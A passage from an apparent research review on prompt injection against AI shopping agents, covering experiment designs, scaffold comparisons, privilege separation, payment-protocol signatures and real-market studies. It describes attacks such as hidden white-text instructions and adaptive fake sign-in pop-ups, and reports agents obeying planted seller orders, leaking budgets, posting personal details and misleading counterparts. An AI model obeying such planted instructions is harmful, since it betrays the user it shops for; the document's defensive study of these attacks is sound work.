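| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

Models exceeded their budgets only at the three of five budget levels that were below the retail price. If the five levels counted equally, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget about 20% of the time at those three. At the lowest level, the budget was below the seller's cost, so no honest deal was possible and the right choice was to walk away.

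GPT-4o-mini was the best at staying within its budget but still overpaid when the budget was generous. A spending limit protects buyers from agents that exceed the budget, but not from agents that overpay within it. The models in this study are now old, and the newer ones among them did better on overpayment, so its rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. But the study gives a reason not to assume that agents never make these mistakes without planted instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget about 12% of the time without being told to, so an order to exceed it would have appeared to work that often even if it had no effect.

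An agent that tells a seller its budget when politely asked is being indiscreet, but it isn't obeying a planted instruction or accepting the seller's authority. The seller may have a good reason to ask, and a rule against revealing the budget "unless necessary" leaves the agent to judge when that is.

StakeBench comes closer to testing an order to disclose. Its planted reviews sometimes led Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never GPT-5, to post its user's personal details publicly. This is little reassurance that GPT-5 would keep a budget private, because discussing a budget with a shop is much more normal for a shopper than posting someone's details in public.

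### Telling obedience from habit

An experiment on budgets should first give each agent a real limit and tell it to keep that limit private. The same seller would then send each agent one of four messages at the same point in the conversation.

| Seller's message | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the budget | How often the agent volunteers it |
| A neutral remark as long as the order | Whether extra text alone changes anything |
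| A polite question about the budget | How often the agent tells anyone who asks |
| An order to state the budget, claiming authority over the agent | How often it complies with an order |

The rise in disclosure caused by the order then splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{order}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{question}} - p_{\text{none}}) + (p_{\text{order}} - p_{\text{question}}).$$

A planted order can raise disclosure both by asking for the budget and by claiming authority. Suppose agents state their budget in 5% of runs unprompted, 40% when asked and 45% when ordered. The order raises disclosure by 40 points, but 35 of those come from a question that any shop could ask openly. Only the other 5 come from the claim of authority, so counting all 40 as obedience would overstate it.

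The researchers would also have to check whether the limit an agent states is its real one. An agent with a \$150 limit that says it can only spend \$115 has answered the seller and may have improved its position, but a simple search for a dollar amount would count that as obedience. They should also report the final price, because if disclosing the limit doesn't change the price, the buyer has lost only some privacy.

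A test of whether agents skip comparisons would have three sellers make offers at set intervals, with the best offer last. In some runs the first seller would add an instruction to stop looking, and in others the last seller would add an instruction to disregard the earlier offers. A hasty agent tends to take the first offer anyway, so the first seller's instruction can't change its behavior much. The last seller's instruction could change it a lot, but only if the agent reads it before paying. The researchers should therefore record when the agent paid and which offers it had seen.

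This experiment could miss an instruction's effect if agents almost always or almost never chose the late offer without it. To prevent this, the researchers could borrow the method of Buecheler and colleagues and make the late offer cheaper, or shorten the wait for it, until agents without the instruction chose it in about half of runs. Under the choice model from ACES, an instruction strong enough to move a 50% choice rate by 10 points would move a 95% rate by less than 2. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 385 runs of each condition.

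Experiments on planted instructions have to keep the user's involvement the same in every run. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, and 35.8% more in a simple game between a buyer and a seller. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user spoke only at the start, and disappeared when the user sent only stock replies. Agents with a user also misled or pressured the other side about twice as often. If the user were active in the control runs and silent in the attacked ones, researchers could mistake the effect of losing the user's help for the effect of the planted instruction.

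If agents revealed budgets more often when ordered to than when asked politely, developers would need to train them to recognise false authority. If polite questions worked just as well, that training would achieve little, and agents would instead need to learn to withhold budgets even when a seller asks politely.

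## How much the software around the model changes the result

A planted instruction can work only if the scaffold passes it to the model and gives the model some way to act on it. The same model can therefore obey often in one product and rarely in another. Switching between ordinary scaffolds has changed attack rates by a few to tens of percentage points, and not always in the same direction. One scaffold cut the rate to zero by keeping review text from the part of the agent that makes purchases, though sellers could still influence the choice in other ways.

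### From the page to the payment

Suppose a seller hides an instruction in a jacket listing as white text on a white background. An agent that works from screenshots never sees it. If the software gives the agent only the page's text, the instruction appears in the middle of the description and looks like the rest of it. An agent that reads the page's code gets both the instruction and the styling that hides it from people, which is a strong hint that something is wrong.

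*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the software around the model changes the result. The study took 100 distinct planted instructions from real websites and had 13 models summarise the pages in each of four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. A snapshot is a structured outline of the page as the browser displays it. The last column is the obedience rate excluding failed runs.

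| What the model received | Obeyed | Run failed | Obeyed, excluding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Page code and the server's response data | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Many runs failed on the longer formats because the page was too long for the model, but these failures explain little of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues think the richer formats help because they show that the text was hidden. Some instructions may also have been lost in the conversion. An instruction in the server's response headers, for example, reaches the model only in the last format. For the instructions that do get through, the 3.9% rate may therefore understate the risk of plain text. The models were only summarising, and many of the instructions asked for odd things such as random numbers, so the ratio between the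 formats is more useful for judging shopping agents than the rates are.

Changing how an agent reads a page may not protect it from an attacker who keeps trying. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. They put pop-ups on copies of ten websites, including Amazon and Walmart. Each pop-up looked like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again, and its button's real destination appeared only in the page's code. An attacking model could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence it was trying to beat.

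The pop-up attacks got both kinds of agent to enter login details, grant a permission or download a file about 92% of the time, averaged over ten defences for one kind and eleven for the other. The defences were detectors, checks on each action, and warnings in the prompt. An ordinary seller would find this attack hard to copy because it requires an advertising slot or another way to put a pop-up on the page.

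An agent's tools determine which planted instructions can do damage. An agent that can't message sellers can't reveal the buyer's budget to them, and one that can only fill a cart can't pay. The agent's task may also affect how readily it obeys. In *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to carry out instructions planted in emails 97% of the time when asked to reply to emails, and 17% of the time when asked to summarise them. This may be because a planted request to send a message resembles what an agent replying to emails is already doing. By the same reasoning, an agent with permission to check out may be easier to push into a purchase than one asked only for a shortlist.

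The software may require the user or a fixed rule to approve a payment, or it may let the agent pay on its own. This can change the measured rate even if the model makes the same choice each time. If the model ranks the wrong jacket first in every run and the user rejects half of the carts, the rate is 100% in a study of rankings but 50% in a study of purchases.

### The same model in different scaffolds

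The shopping comparison by Wang and colleagues fits this question most closely because both scaffolds faced the same attacks in the same shop. Cao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 in BrowserUse and in Anthropic's computer-use set-up, which works from screenshots and includes Anthropic's protective layer. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 office work in three personal-assistant scaffolds. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a Claude Opus model worked on identical booby-trapped software projects in two coding tools.

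| Test | Model | Attack success in each scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, shopping | GPT-5 | NanoBrowser 42%, BrowserUse 53% |
| Wang and colleagues, shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | NanoBrowser 69%, BrowserUse 54% |
| Cao and colleagues, copy of Amazon | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Computer-use set-up 32%, BrowserUse 100% |
| Cao and colleagues, copy of Messenger | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Computer-use set-up 46%, BrowserUse 17% |
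| Wei and colleagues, text in web pages | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw 20%, NemoClaw 21%, Nanobot 33% |
| Wei and colleagues, all channels | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw 40%, NemoClaw 46%, Nanobot 49% |
| *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, coding (attack not detected) | Claude Opus | Claude Code 0 of 10, Copilot CLI 21 of 30 |

The gap on the copy of Amazon is wide partly because Cao and colleagues gave the two scaffolds different attacks. Many of the attacks on Anthropic's computer-use set-up required the agent to work with files on the user's machine, which gave it more chances to fail. Counting attempts as well as successes reduces this problem, and the rates still differ, at 48% and 100%. But on the copy of Messenger, Anthropic's set-up was the less safe of the two.

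Some attacks on Gemini in BrowserUse probably failed because the agent itself malfunctioned, so its lower rate there is not clearly a sign of protection either. Wang and colleagues saw erratic behaviour, such as endless loops, in 29% of its attacked runs in BrowserUse and 10% of those in NanoBrowser.

The differences that Wei and colleagues found could be due to chance. They wrote 40 cases for each channel, so 20% and 33% are about 8 and 13 successes. The more interesting result is that NemoClaw did no better than OpenClaw, even though NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. A sandbox can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but it cannot detect that the agent has copied the wrong account number into a draft email. It also would not stop an agent from picking the wrong jacket.

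The coding comparison is the clearest because only the scaffold changed. Claude Code has a checkpoint before it runs anything, so the model can act if it has identified something suspicious, whereas Copilot CLI runs the code and reports afterwards. Copilot CLI did better on a second version of the attack because of a prompt that stresses security.

*Trojan Horse* (2026), another study of coding agents, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Changing the model within one scaffold moved attack success by 22 to 31 points, while changing the scaffold around one model moved it by at most 9.1 points, and by less than 3 for Opus 4.8. The researchers advise developers to choose a safe model first. Both results can be right if different scaffolds stop different kinds of attack, because success rates could then vary widely between scaffolds on a single attack but be similar when averaged over many.

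Replaying old attacks can also give misleading comparisons between scaffolds. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had already worked in one coding scaffold and tried them in two others. Because the first scaffold had failed against every attack selected, the others could only match it or look safer. The paper therefore treats its results as conditional on the first success, and warns that a ranking of models in one scaffold may not hold in another.

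The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, also affects results when there is no attacker. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But one Qwen model went from the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) to the least compliant when it had to search for the rules itself (82.1%). Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on 156 cases, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

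Adding a warning to the prompt is the easiest change to make to a scaffold, but the results are mixed. Cao and colleagues found that a warning lowered attack success for some pairings of model and website and raised it for others. In *INFUSE*, stricter instructions reduced attack success more than any other defence. Rewriting the incoming text helped on average but made GPT-4o mini and one Qwen model slightly easier to attack. Developers therefore need to test a defence with the model it will protect.

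### Letting reviews through only as numbers

Privilege separation splits an agent into a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions but never sees that text. In the strictest version, the quarantined model can't pass any information to the privileged one. This would protect a shopping agent from instructions planted in reviews, but the agent also couldn't use reviews to choose products.

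*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* proposes a compromise in which the quarantined model may answer only with whole numbers, decimals, true or false, or a choice from a list written in advance, none of which can contain an instruction from a seller.

The researchers tried this on a GPT-4o agent in the simulated store WebShop, running each of 500 shopping requests five times. The agent turns the request into a search, opens products from the results, and buys one that seems to match. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The attacker added a fake safety alert to one review of the right product that told the agent to leave the page and buy something else.

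In the protected version, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and from 0 to 10 on how relevant it is. The buying model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. Each review can produce only one of 121 pairs of scores (11 times 11), so the text of the fake alert can't reach the buying model. The researchers built similar protection for an agent that schedules meetings and one that fixes software bugs.

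| Agent | Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The shopping agent completed 109 tasks without protection and 112 with it, so the design did not visibly hurt its performance. But WebShop scores a purchase on whether it has the requested features and price, which an agent can usually find without reading any reviews. The bug-fixing agent needed the original text, and its successes fell by a third. Someone who wants a jacket that isn't tight across the shoulders also needs an agent that can read the reviews, because a support score of 8 doesn't show how the jacket fits.

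The protection also leaves a large gap for malicious sellers, because only the reviews go through the quarantined model. The buying model still reads the rest of the product page, including the seller's description, so the 0% applies only to malicious reviewers. Closing the gap would mean converting the description as well, for example into a price, a weight and a yes or no for "waterproof".

### What a restricted answer can still get wrong

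An instruction in a review can still make the quarantined model give a misleading score, but taking the median of the scores limits the damage. If five honest reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and adding one malicious score of 0 leaves it at 8, while the average falls from 8.2 to 6.8. The attacker would need six zeros to bring the median down to 0. The median doesn't protect a new product with only one honest review, since a 9 and a 0 give a median of 4.5.

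Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, a product recommender that reads reviews of products such as toasters and lists the good and bad points of each. If one model reads all the reviews together, an instruction in a single review could lead it to recommend a different toaster. They first consider requiring the model to quote a review for every point. A user can then check why the system recommended a toaster, but not why it rejected the others, so an instruction to criticize a rival could go unnoticed.

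Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a safer design in which a separate copy of the model reads each review and ticks items on a fixed list, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A final step adds up the ticks and recommends the best products. A malicious review can still make the model tick every item for the product it promotes, but the researchers accept this because a fake glowing review could do the same.

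That argument is weaker for sellers' descriptions. A toaster may have 200 reviews, most of them honest, but it has only one description, and the seller wrote it. Suppose the list has five items and honestly described toasters earn three or four ticks. If a seller's planted instruction earns its toaster all five, that toaster will win every time, even though the agent compared them all. Adding up can't help when there is only one source, so the system would have to take each fact from somewhere the seller doesn't control, such as the marketplace's own ratings.

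Restricted answers do help with some false claims. In Louck and colleagues' study, agents rejected a software package because a rival's description said the package was no longer in development. A system that reads each description separately and records only facts about that seller's own product has nowhere to record a claim about a rival, although a seller could still lie about its own goods.

The fixed plan that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for a booking assistant has a similar limit. If the plan is to search, compare and buy one jacket, a listing can't add a second purchase, but it can still influence which jacket the agent buys, because the plan leaves that choice open.

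### What a signature proves

The January 2026 test of Google's AP2 by Debi and colleagues used four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to handle shopping, the merchant's catalogue, payment processing and the user's credentials. The user had to approve and sign the request, the cart and the payment.

The test had 30 trials. Ten were controls, ten had an instruction planted in a product description, and ten tested a separate attack in which a malicious user tried to get other customers' data. In all ten runs with a planted instruction, the agent ranked the promoted product first, before there was a cart to sign. In six of them, that product clearly conflicted with something the user had asked for, such as a brand.

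A valid signature on the cart proves that whoever holds the user's key approved those items at that price, and that nobody has changed the cart since. It doesn't prove that the listing was accurate, that the agent looked at other shops, or that the user would have approved if they had seen the alternatives. A cart with a poor jacket at \$149 passes the same checks as one with a good jacket at \$110.

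Signed records are more useful after something goes wrong. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), they can show in a dispute what information each party received, but they don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that read everything a hotel website showed for the dates and still couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. If it had booked, the only record of the displayed terms would have been its own, and that record is unreliable when an agent has followed a planted instruction.

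In the test by Debi and colleagues, a user who looked at the cart could have noticed the wrong brand and refused to sign. Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops secure sign-in standards, and published version 0.2. This version lets agents pay while the user is absent, on instructions the user approved earlier, so the user doesn't always have a chance to check the cart.

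AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a signed record of what the user is buying and a linked one for the payment. It leaves the details of catalogues to other protocols, although sellers' text reaches the agent through catalogues. AP2's *Privacy and Security* calls the user "the ultimate authority", but an absent user can exercise that authority only through limits they signed in advance.

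### Spending limits and user confirmation

The limits can cover price, timing and attributes of the item, such as size and colour, according to *Agents of Commerce*, an explainer on AP2. How much these limits and asking the user to confirm help depends on what the seller tells the agent to do.

| Planted order | Spending limit | User confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the budget | No protection, and the limit may itself reveal the budget | Works only if the user checks messages before the agent sends them |
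| Skip comparisons | Caps the price but not the loss of a better offer | Weak, because the user sees one cart and not the missing alternatives |
| Pay | Strong if it covers the payee, the total and the number of purchases | Strong if the user reads the details |

When an agent reveals the user's budget, it does so during the conversation, long before payment, so the user would have to confirm every message to prevent it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be a small burden on a desktop screen and a much larger one by voice. A signed price limit could even make the leak worse. Debi and colleagues describe the merchant as checking all the signed records before the sale goes through, and one of those records may contain the limit. The price of the current purchase is settled by then, but the shop could keep the limit on file for the next one.

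Developers could keep the buyer's price limit from the agent that talks to sellers and have a separate program check each offer against it, so the agent has no figure to reveal. But the agent still has to bargain. If it buys as soon as an offer passes the check, it will probably pay close to the limit, as the buyer agents in Microsoft's bargaining test did.

For an order to skip comparisons, a limit sets a ceiling on the damage. Let $L$ be the purchases on offer that satisfy the limits, and $u(c)$ the benefit to the buyer of purchase $c$. If the agent can buy only once and must choose from $L$, then

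$$\text{loss} \le \max_{c \in L} u(c) - \min_{c \in L} u(c).$$

Suppose the good jacket is worth \$160 to the buyer and costs \$110, a gain of \$50. The poor one is worth \$90 and costs \$149, a loss of \$59. Both prices are under the \$150 limit, so a planted instruction could leave the buyer up to \$109 worse off than buying the good jacket. Lowering the limit to \$120 would rule out the poor jacket, but also any excellent one at \$130. Requiring a marketplace rating of at least four stars might rule out only the poor jacket, provided the seller can't fake the rating.

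Asking the user to confirm the purchase does little here because nothing in the cart looks wrong. The confirmation screen would be more useful if it also showed which shops the agent had contacted and what they offered. Ordinary software should compile that list from the agent's log, since a model that has obeyed the seller may also write a misleading summary.

Both measures work best against planted instructions to pay. A list of permitted payees blocks payments to anyone else, and a confirmation screen lets the user spot an item they never asked for. The spending limit has to cover the total as well as each purchase, or an agent could buy five \$149 jackets without exceeding it. Neither measure helps if the agent types the user's password into a fake sign-in page, as in the pop-up attacks by Zhang and colleagues, because the harm is done before any payment needs approval.

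### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

If researchers test every model in every scaffold, they can divide the differences into parts. Write the attack rate of model $i$ in scaffold $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + m_i + s_j + c_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $m_i$ is the effect of the model, $s_j$ is the effect of the scaffold, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever depends on the particular pairing. For the four shopping rates from Wang and colleagues, the model accounts for 53% of the variance, the scaffold for 1% and the pairing for 46%. Someone who looked only at the scaffolds' averages would conclude that they hardly matter, when nearly half of the variation depends on which model goes into which scaffold.

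The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on which scaffolds are compared. If a third scaffold isolated sellers' text so well that both models had a rate of zero, that share would jump from 1% to about 92%, even though neither model had changed. This may be the main reason studies disagree. *Trojan Horse* compared coding tools that people use for general work and found small differences. The WebShop experiment compared a scaffold with no protection to one built to block the attack, and found that the scaffold determined the result.

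A better test would run several current models in the same shop, each in an ordinary scaffold and in one that isolates sellers' descriptions as well as reviews. Researchers would also change one part of the scaffold at a time, such as the page reader, the tools or the approval step. Each pairing of model and scaffold would need its own control condition, a count of good purchases, and new attacks written for it, so that no scaffold benefits from facing attacks designed for another.

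Detecting whether a change of scaffold shifts one model's obedience rate by 10 points more than another's takes about 780 runs for each combination of model and scaffold when rates are near 50%, or some 3,100 runs for two models in two scaffolds. The most informative comparison would be between a weak model in the isolating scaffold and the best model in the ordinary one. If the weak model obeyed sellers' instructions less often and still bought the right things, the scaffold would deserve most of the credit, and shoppers could worry less about which model their agent runs on. If the best model's rate stayed near zero in every scaffold, even against attacks written for that model, isolation would add little beyond a backup safeguard.

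## How closely the tests resemble agents in use

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can shop, in September 2026. By the last week of November, Muse was placing more than half of the orders from AI agents in one large sales dataset. *Magentic Marketplace*, *AgentLAB* and StakeBench came out before the launch, so none could include it. How well their results apply to Muse and its rivals depends on how closely the tests resemble ordinary shopping.

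### The agents people shop with

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders at the shops that use Forter's fraud-prevention service. From 23 to 29 November, the week of Black Friday, Muse placed 53% of agents' orders, xAI's Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18% and an agent called Instinct 6%. Google and ChatGPT Agent, a separate OpenAI product, placed 2% each.

Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent buy through a shop's ordinary web pages, filling in forms as a person would. ChatGPT and Google check out through a commerce protocol. Agents using web pages placed 15% of the orders in the week of 7 September and 80% by late November. A test of protocol checkouts would therefore have matched most orders in early September but only a fifth of them by late November.

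The security company HUMAN counts agents' requests to websites instead of their orders. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that Muse made 59% of those requests in October and Perplexity's Comet browser made 3.6%. Counting requests gives more weight to agents that load many pages per purchase, but Muse has more than half by either measure. Product and search pages, where sellers have the most room to write, received 85% of the requests.

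Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes Muse as an agent with its own browser that works across the apps a person uses daily and learns from their conversations. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate. Because Muse browses the web, sellers and reviewers can try to influence it with anything they can put on a page.

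Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user hasn't approved. Sentinel might block a payment to a stranger, but it seems less likely to stop Muse from choosing a worse jacket, because the user asked Muse to choose a jacket.

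Meta has promised to keep people's conversations with Muse away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). That promise does not cover what Muse might tell a seller while bargaining.

ChatGPT checks out through OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, in which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout. An agent that reads only OpenAI's product feed is exposed to sellers' descriptions but not to individual reviews. Reviewers' text can still reach an agent that also reads ordinary web pages for advice, and it can reach ChatGPT Agent, which uses shops' own pages.

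Muse's large share of orders makes the average risk hard to guess. Suppose every other agent obeyed a certain planted instruction 5% of the time. The average across all orders would be about 2% if Muse never obeyed it and 55% if Muse always did. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes Muse's design so that people can judge how far to trust it, but a description of safeguards can't replace a measurement of how often Muse obeys planted instructions.

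### The tests beside Muse

Two studies come closer to real use than most simulations. In *Nudging Our Future*, a Brown University thesis, Shulman (2025) tested Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic's employees. The table compares both studies with two of the main tests and with Muse.

| | *Magentic Marketplace* | StakeBench | Shulman | Project Deal | Muse |
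|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Seven models, the newest from late 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Muse Spark |
| Scaffold | Five fixed actions, no browser | BrowserUse, NanoBrowser | Operator | Custom prompts in Slack | Own browser, plus Sentinel |
| Shops | Invented | Working imitation | Toy shop with four pencils | Colleagues selling real goods | Real |
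| Pages with a planted order | One or more in every attacked run | One or more in every attacked run | None, only sales cues | None reported | Unknown |
| Encounters | One market, then a restart | One task, then a restart | One purchase, then a restart | A week of bargaining | Repeated |
| Reputation and refunds | No refunds or new reviews | Ratings, but refunds not counted | Random ratings, no refunds | Buyers and sellers meet at work | Depends on the shop |
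| Approval | None | Given in advance | Agent told not to ask | None | Every purchase |
| Real money | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The share of pages with a planted order probably makes the biggest difference. Researchers put an order in every attacked run because they want to know what happens when an agent meets one. A shopper also needs to know how often that happens. If a share $s$ of listings contain an order, an agent obeys each one it reads with probability $p$, and it reads $k$ listings, the chance that it obeys at least once is

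$$1 - (1 - s\,p)^k.$$

Suppose one listing in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, the agent reads 20 listings per trip, and it obeys half the planted instructions it reads. A test would show a 50% obedience rate, but only about 1% of shopping trips would go wrong. Over a year of weekly trips, the chance of at least one bad trip would be 41%. If the agent obeyed only 2% of planted instructions, that yearly chance would be about 2%. The real risk could be higher if sellers concentrate their instructions in popular searches, since this calculation assumes they are spread evenly.

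Because of the approval step, the tests also overstate the risk in ordinary use, though how much depends on what the seller requests. Many users would notice StakeBench's substitutes on Muse's approval screen, since they had named a different product. Approval protects them much less when a seller gets the agent to skip comparisons or reveal their budget.

Reputation probably lowers rates in real use too. A shop that tricks agents risks bad reviews and returns, and agents can read those reviews before buying. A low rating undid most of the effect of the false claims in the Diet Pepsi experiment. But refunds help only people who realise they bought the wrong thing.

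The tests used older models, which probably raises the measured rates, since newer models from some developers resist planted instructions better. This is a weak reason to trust Muse in particular, because models of the same age still differ greatly between developers. The scaffold could raise or lower the rate. StakeBench's agents browse as Muse does, but they lack a second agent like Sentinel. *Magentic Marketplace* puts the planted text directly in the search results, whereas a browsing agent might never open the page that contains it.

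Real money changes people's behavior more than the model's. Forter reported that agents' orders averaged \$218 over the Black Friday period, compared with \$98 for people buying directly. Users may check a \$218 cart more carefully than a \$15 one, which would lower the rate of completed purchases. A larger order also gives the seller more reason to plant instructions.

### Where the tests are too easy on agents

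Real sellers can change their text when it doesn't work. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a manipulative restaurant uses the same description until the run ends, even if every buyer agent ignores it. Suppose a real shop tries ten wordings, each on 1,000 visits from agents. If nine lead to a sale 5% of the time and the tenth does 8% of the time, the shop would usually be able to tell that the tenth works better and keep it. The shop would need only its own sales records, not the access to the agent's reasoning that *AgentLAB* gave its attacking model.

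Some shops can also tell when a visitor is an agent. Forter advises shops to recognise agents that prove their identity with signed requests, so that fraud filters don't block them. A dishonest shop could use the same signal to show agents a planted instruction that human customers never see. That would make the instruction harder to report and the seller less likely to be caught. Sellers on a large marketplace have less chance to do this because the marketplace controls the page.

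Agents in use also know more about their users than most test agents do. Muse can learn from months of conversations, and the permissions GeekRadar describes include reading the user's inbox. A test agent may know only a delivery address and a budget. An instruction to disclose information could therefore do more damage in real use, even if agents obeyed it no more often. Agents might also obey it more often, because a user who has told their agent about a new job or an upcoming wedding has given it more to mention while bargaining.

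Most tests clear the agent's memory after each task, so false information from one task can't affect the next. An agent with long-term memory could store a seller's false claim that its user prefers one brand, which could affect many later purchases. A record of bad purchases could also protect the user by helping the agent avoid dishonest shops. Researchers would need to test agents over several shopping trips to learn which effect is larger.

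### Operator and the four pencils

In April 2025, Shulman tested whether common sales tricks would work on Operator, an agent that OpenAI had already released. Operator ran on GPT-4o, read screenshots and controlled a virtual mouse and keyboard. Shulman built a website that sold four pencils, all shown with the same picture, and asked Operator to buy the best one based on price, rating and anything else relevant.

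In each run of the first experiment, one pencil had a "Buy Now" button, a low-stock warning or a sign that it was popular with other customers. The site randomly assigned each pencil's position, rating and price, which ranged from \$10 to \$20. Shulman did 201 runs of Operator with each cue and fitted a choice model like the one used in ACES.

| Cue | Odds of purchase multiplied by | Roughly equal to a price cut of |
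|---|---|---|
| "Buy Now" button | 2.9 | \$2.60 |
| Popularity | 2.3 | \$1.50 |
| Low stock | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Each price cut is the cue's effect divided by the effect of a dollar in the same model. The "Buy Now" result may partly reflect the user's instructions, because Shulman had told Operator to proceed efficiently and the button let it order straight from the product list.

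In the second experiment, the two best pencils had the same price and rating, and one of them had a cue. Operator chose the pencil with the cue in 16 of 20 runs for each of the three cues. The low-stock warning did as well as the others, which is odd because it had no clear effect in 201 earlier runs. A weak cue can matter more when two products tie, but even with the strongest effect within the first experiment's margin of error, Operator would choose the pencil with the warning in about 63% of ties, or 12 or 13 of 20 runs. Luck may explain the other three or four.

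Shulman also priced the pencil with the cue between one cent and \$3 above its equally rated rival. Signs of popularity could still lead Operator to buy it, which cost the user extra money. But the cues were meant to persuade and contained no instructions, so the study doesn't measure how often Operator obeyed planted instructions.

Shulman also removed a safeguard by instructing Operator to finish without asking permission. Operator normally paused for the user at sensitive steps such as checkout. Skipping these pauses was a sensible way to record hundreds of choices, but a typical user would have had a chance to reject the pencil.

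Cao and colleagues tested planted instructions on a released system, Anthropic's computer-use set-up running Claude Sonnet 3.7. Neither this test nor the one of Operator provides much evidence about shopping in late 2026. Forter's list of agents placing orders in November doesn't include Operator, and Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old. Even a new test of Comet would cover only a small part of the shopping that agents do.

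Companies can also change a released agent at any time without changing its name. For an outside test to be useful, testers should report the date, the number of trials and the settings, and repeat the trials after any fix. The repeat trials should also include reworded instructions, since a filter that blocks the original text may miss a paraphrase.

### Real goods, but no attackers

Project Deal used real money and real goods, unlike the simulations. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each employee had \$100 to spend. The agents advertised more than 500 items in a Slack channel, bargained in ordinary language and reached 186 deals worth just over \$4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

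The agents closed every deal without checking with their principals, which Anthropic doesn't recommend outside the experiment. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that an approval step would probably have prevented.

Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt by participants to manipulate the agents, and says it did not make the market "especially competitive or adversarial". It raises prompt injection only as a concern for future markets. The 186 deals therefore can't be counted as cases in which agents resisted planted instructions. If no agent met such an instruction, the experiment can't provide an obedience rate, and the rule for tests with no failures doesn't apply.

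The participants also had good reason to treat each other well. One asked Claude to be nice because the buyers would be coworkers. A seller who deals with thousands of strangers' agents has much less to lose from one unhappy customer.

In one exchange, an agent looking for a bicycle announced to the whole market that it had up to \$100 to spend. A seller asked \$75 for a broken folding bike, and the two agents settled on \$65. The announcement may have raised the price, since the same buyer got the same bike for \$38 in another version of the market. In that version the seller's agent ran on a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

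Anthropic ran three extra versions of its test in which no goods were exchanged. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid \$2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer and earned \$2.68 more as a seller. The average price was \$20.05, so a buyer with the weaker agent lost about 12% of the average price.

The participants hardly noticed that Haiku got them worse deals than Opus. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. If people can't see a loss of this size when they compare results side by side, they probably won't notice when a planted instruction makes their agent skip a better offer. A low number of complaints or refunds would then be weak evidence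 that agents are safe.

### Models that suspect a test

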